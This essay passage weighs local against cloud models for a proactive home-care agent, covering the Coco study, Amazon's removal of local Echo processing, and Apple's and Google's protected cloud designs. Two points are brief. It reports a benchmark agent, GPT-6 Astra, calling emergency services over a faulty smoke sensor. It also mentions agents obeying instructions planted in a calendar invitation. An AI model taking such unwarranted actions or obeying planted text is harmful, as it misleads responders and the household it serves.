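A local model processes screenshots along with the user's clicks and keystrokes. Every few seconds it writes a short description of what the user is doing and probably wants, and decides whether to offer help. To keep up, the software drops screenshots that barely differ from the last one and postpones learning until the user is idle.

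Coco learns from the offers that people accept or dismiss. An agent that learned only from these could stop making offers, so Coco also searches its records for times when it stayed silent and the person then got stuck, repeated the same steps or asked an AI system for help. It treats these as likely missed chances to help. An agent in Ruth's kitchen could similarly learn from a burnt pan found in the morning, but nothing would reveal a fall that she got up from and never mentioned.

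The study tested three local models on recorded computer tasks. Another model simulated four kinds of user and decided when each would have wanted help. Before learning, the local models rarely offered help at the right moment, with F1 scores of 0.12 to 0.19 out of 1. After learning, their best scores were 0.35 to 0.48.

A model with 9 billion parameters scored highest. After learning, it caught 49% of the needs, up from 17%, and 48% of its offers were welcome. Its false-alarm rate rose more than fivefold, from 4.7% to 24.9%, although Shao and colleagues call the false-alarm rates after learning "slightly higher".

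That rate fits the other figures only if it is a share of the moments when nobody needed help. A detector that went off on a quarter of Ruth's safe nights would wake the household about 90 times a year.

The same model scored 0.81 for a simulated user who was eager for help but only 0.21 for a reserved one. Ruth may well be closer to the reserved user.

Ten people then used Coco on their own computers for a week, running the 9-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card. On the first day, six of the ten got no suggestion they found useful. The average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515, but the true scores are probably lower because the researchers counted a miss only when someone asked for help while Coco was silent.

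The model that observes the screen runs locally, but the model that does the work benefits from being larger and currently runs in the cloud. The cloud model receives context from Coco's memory, so private details can still leave the computer. The researchers haven't measured how much electricity constant observation uses. A machine that averaged 100 watts would use about 876 kilowatt-hours a year.

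A home would be harder for an agent to interpret than a desktop. Coco watches one known person, and much of what that person is doing appears as text on the screen. Ruth shares her kitchen with three other people, and an agent there would have no text explaining why she is sitting still.

### Good enough for which job?

These small models were fairly good at carrying out commands but much worse at judging when to step in, which is what makes an agent proactive. Results on that judgment vary by test, however. ContextAgent's 7-billion-parameter model agreed with annotators about whether to help in 89% of everyday situations, though most of these were easier to interpret than a silent kitchen.

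A small model is much more likely to manage if the household gives it a narrow task rather than an instruction to look after the family. To notice an unattended hob, for example, an agent needs the hob's state, a motion sensor and a clock. A simple rule could use these to decide when to ask Ruth about it, and the language model would only have to phrase the question and interpret her answer.

Fine-tuning also helps, as HomeLLaMA shows, but mainly in situations that resemble the training data, and the situations that matter most may not.

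Larger models also fail, which is a good reason not to assume that a cloud model is safe. In HomeLoop, GPT-6 Astra called the emergency services over a faulty smoke sensor, and in PersonalHomeBench a model with 20 billion parameters wrote far more workable plans than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results don't show that small models are equally safe, and the two may fail in different ways. Gemma 4 31B, for example, was more restrained than GPT-6 Astra but missed nearly all the emergency calls it should have made.

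Some invented numbers illustrate how much worse a weaker model might perform. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there is real danger in the kitchen on one night in 500. Suppose also that a cloud model misses 5% of the dangers and gives a false alarm on 2% of safe nights, while a local model misses 15% and gives a false alarm on 5%. The local model would then miss one extra danger about every 14 years and give about eighteen false alarms a year instead of seven.

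In return, the company would get no data about Ruth's movements at night. Many people would accept that trade, particularly if an ordinary smoke alarm caught some of the dangers the model missed. But the one extra miss could be a fatal fall. The family would notice the false alarms much sooner and might unplug the agent because of them.

### The setting that Amazon removed

A local model protects the family's data only while the company keeps the processing in the home. Amazon used to offer a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which let an Echo carry out commands without first sending the audio to Amazon's servers. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* reports that on 14 March 2025 Amazon emailed customers who had turned the setting on. From 28 March, their devices would send every request to the cloud, even if they didn't want Alexa+, which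 was launching that day.

Amazon said it was adding generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". It promised to encrypt requests in transit and delete the recordings after processing them. Customers could still choose not to save recordings, but then Alexa would no longer recognise individual voices, so personal reminders and similar features would stop working. Amazon told Popular Science that it was focusing on the privacy controls customers used most.

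Amazon gave two weeks' notice before ending local processing for Echo customers who had found the privacy setting and turned it on. Its reason may have been sincere, since the new Alexa+ features did need larger models than an Echo could run. But that doesn't explain why a customer who wanted the old Alexa to set a kitchen timer also had to send the request to the cloud.

A buyer who wants more certainty can look for a device that keeps working without an internet connection, and test this by unplugging the router. The family could also set the router to block all traffic from the agent except messages to Ben. Monitoring the amount of traffic would be less reliable. A video stream would stand out, but a text diary of the household is so small that it could easily go unnoticed.

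### Whom each design asks the family to trust

A family can use a large model without sending all its data to an ordinary cloud service. The agent can run locally and send out only difficult cases, or it can use servers designed so that even the company running them can't read the data.

| Design | What leaves the house for processing | What the family has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fully local, as in AdaHome | Nothing | The device's software, its future updates and everyone who can get into the device |
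| Local, with difficult cases sent to the cloud, as in HomeLLaMA and Coco | A disguised command, or context from the agent's memory | All of that, plus the rule for what to send and the company that receives it |
| Protected cloud, as in Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute | Whatever the large model needs, in encrypted form | The device, the company's chips and server software, and the outsiders who inspect them |

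Sending difficult cases to the cloud works well when someone is there to give permission. HomeLLaMA does this only after the user has rejected a plan and agreed to consult the cloud. At 02:15, nobody has made a request or is available to approve one, so a proactive agent would have to handle the case locally or send the data without permission.

A small model is also most likely to be unsure when something unusual is happening. An agent that sent out 1% of its descriptions might send the night Ruth fell, the afternoon she cried and the evening Ana and Ben argued. The company would get very little data, but it would include much of what the family most wanted to keep private.

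**Protected cloud processing** tries to avoid this problem by making the server unable to keep or reveal what it receives. Apple has used such a system since 2024. Before sending data, an Apple device requires the server to prove cryptographically which software it is running, and it sends nothing if that software doesn't match a public record. The device encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. The server deletes the data after answering, and Apple's staff cannot log in to view it. Apple publishes the server software so that outside researchers can inspect it.

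Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025, initially for features on its Pixel phones. It runs Gemini models on Google's own chips in a sealed environment, with similar checks before a device connects. Google says not even Google can see the data.

These systems seriously challenge the argument for local models, because they offer a large model with much less exposure than an ordinary cloud service. But Ana and Ben can't check the proof themselves. They have to trust that the company designed the chips properly and that researchers will notice if it didn't. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract secrets from Intel's SGX, an earlier kind of protected hardware. A local computer may have flaws too, but an attacker would have to break into each home's computer separately unless the same flaw let them in everywhere.

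Cult of Mac reports that Apple writes and searches descriptions of camera footage partly on the device and partly through Private Cloud Compute. Apple says it stores Home app data in a form it can't read, and that communication with accessories is end-to-end encrypted.

KSL's *Apple's HomeView brings personalized Siri to smart home* (2026) reports that Apple promises safeguards to keep it from obtaining the iPhone data that Siri uses. In Levytam's *Apple Explains How HomeView Protects Camera and Microphone Data* (2026), Apple says the display protects face and voice recognition with Secure Exclaves, parts of the system isolated from the rest of the software. Indicators also show when the camera or microphone is active.

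Most of these promises concern what Apple or an intruder can learn. Apple also says that each person's content "stays private from others" in the home. According to AppleInsider's *No biometrics are needed for HomeView to show a user's personal data* (2026), the display relies on a person's other Apple devices to show that content. A family would want to know whether others can see a person's content when that person goes out and leaves their phone charging beside the display.

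Apple also says that "only you and the people you choose" can access Home app data. If Ana set up the home, she chooses those people. The encryption would keep Apple, but not Ben, from reading about Ruth's nights.

### What stays exposed inside the house

Ruth may worry much more about what her son learns about her than about what reaches a company's servers, and a local model can give Ben the same summary each morning as a cloud model would. Running the model locally could even lead to more monitoring, because a family that would never send bathroom sounds to a company might accept a microphone there once they read on the box that nothing leaves the house.

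Keeping all the data at home may also leave Ruth with fewer legal rights. EU data protection law lets her ask a company that holds her data for a copy or demand that it delete the data. But if the only copy is on a computer that Ben runs for the family, there may be no company to ask, and because of the law's household exemption, Ben may not have to answer her.

A local agent could be even worse for someone whose partner is abusive. A cloud provider can lock an abuser out of an account or keep a record of who looked at what, but the abuser could own the device that runs a local agent and delete its records.

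A burglar could also steal the box, with years of descriptions stored on it, and police with a warrant could seize it without involving the maker. Encrypting the disk protects the data when the computer is switched off, but an agent that works all night has to keep the disk unlocked. If the computer unlocks the disk by itself after a power cut, a thief may only need to plug it in. Limiting the log to two weeks would protect Ruth more than running the model at home does.

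Without updates, the computer keeps security flaws that attackers know about, but updates also let the maker change what data the software sends, as Amazon did. To reduce this risk, the maker could publish each update for outsiders to inspect and let owners install security fixes without accepting new features.

Even when the model runs locally, other devices in the home may send out their own data. If the hob reports to its manufacturer, the manufacturer learns that someone turned it on at 02:10. Like a cloud model, a local model can leak a secret in an email or follow an instruction planted in a calendar invitation.

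### Ruth's nights with a local model

Suppose Ana and Ben move the agent's model and memory onto a computer in the hall cupboard. They turn off the cloud model and keep everything else, including the messages to Ben and the connected hob. The move would affect what others can learn about Ruth as follows:

| Who could learn that Ruth gets up at two | Does the local model prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Staff who review transcripts at the agent's maker | Yes, if the software sends no logs or error reports |
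| A hacker who breaks into the maker's servers | Yes, as long as the maker keeps no backup |
| Police with a warrant for the maker's records | Yes, but they can get a warrant for the computer instead |
| Someone with Ben's password | Only if nobody can read the log from outside the house |
| A thief who takes the computer | No, and it now holds the whole history |
| Ben, reading the morning summary | No |
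| Joan, when the agent speaks over coffee | No |
| The cousin, from hints in an email about holiday rooms | No |
| The shop that sells the bed alarm | No |
| The hob's manufacturer | No, unless the family disconnects the hob from the internet |

The first three are still worth preventing, because they involve strangers and a single breach at the maker could expose thousands of households at once. But the local model makes no difference in the rows involving the people whose opinion of Ruth matters most, such as Ben and Joan.

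The family would have to deal with those rows separately. They could turn off the morning summary, have the agent say only "the hob is on" when there are visitors, and give Ruth the password to her own records. None of these measures requires a local model.

Some disclosure is also part of the agent's purpose. If Ruth doesn't answer at 02:20, the computer in the cupboard has to message Ben that his mother is up, which sends that information outside the house.
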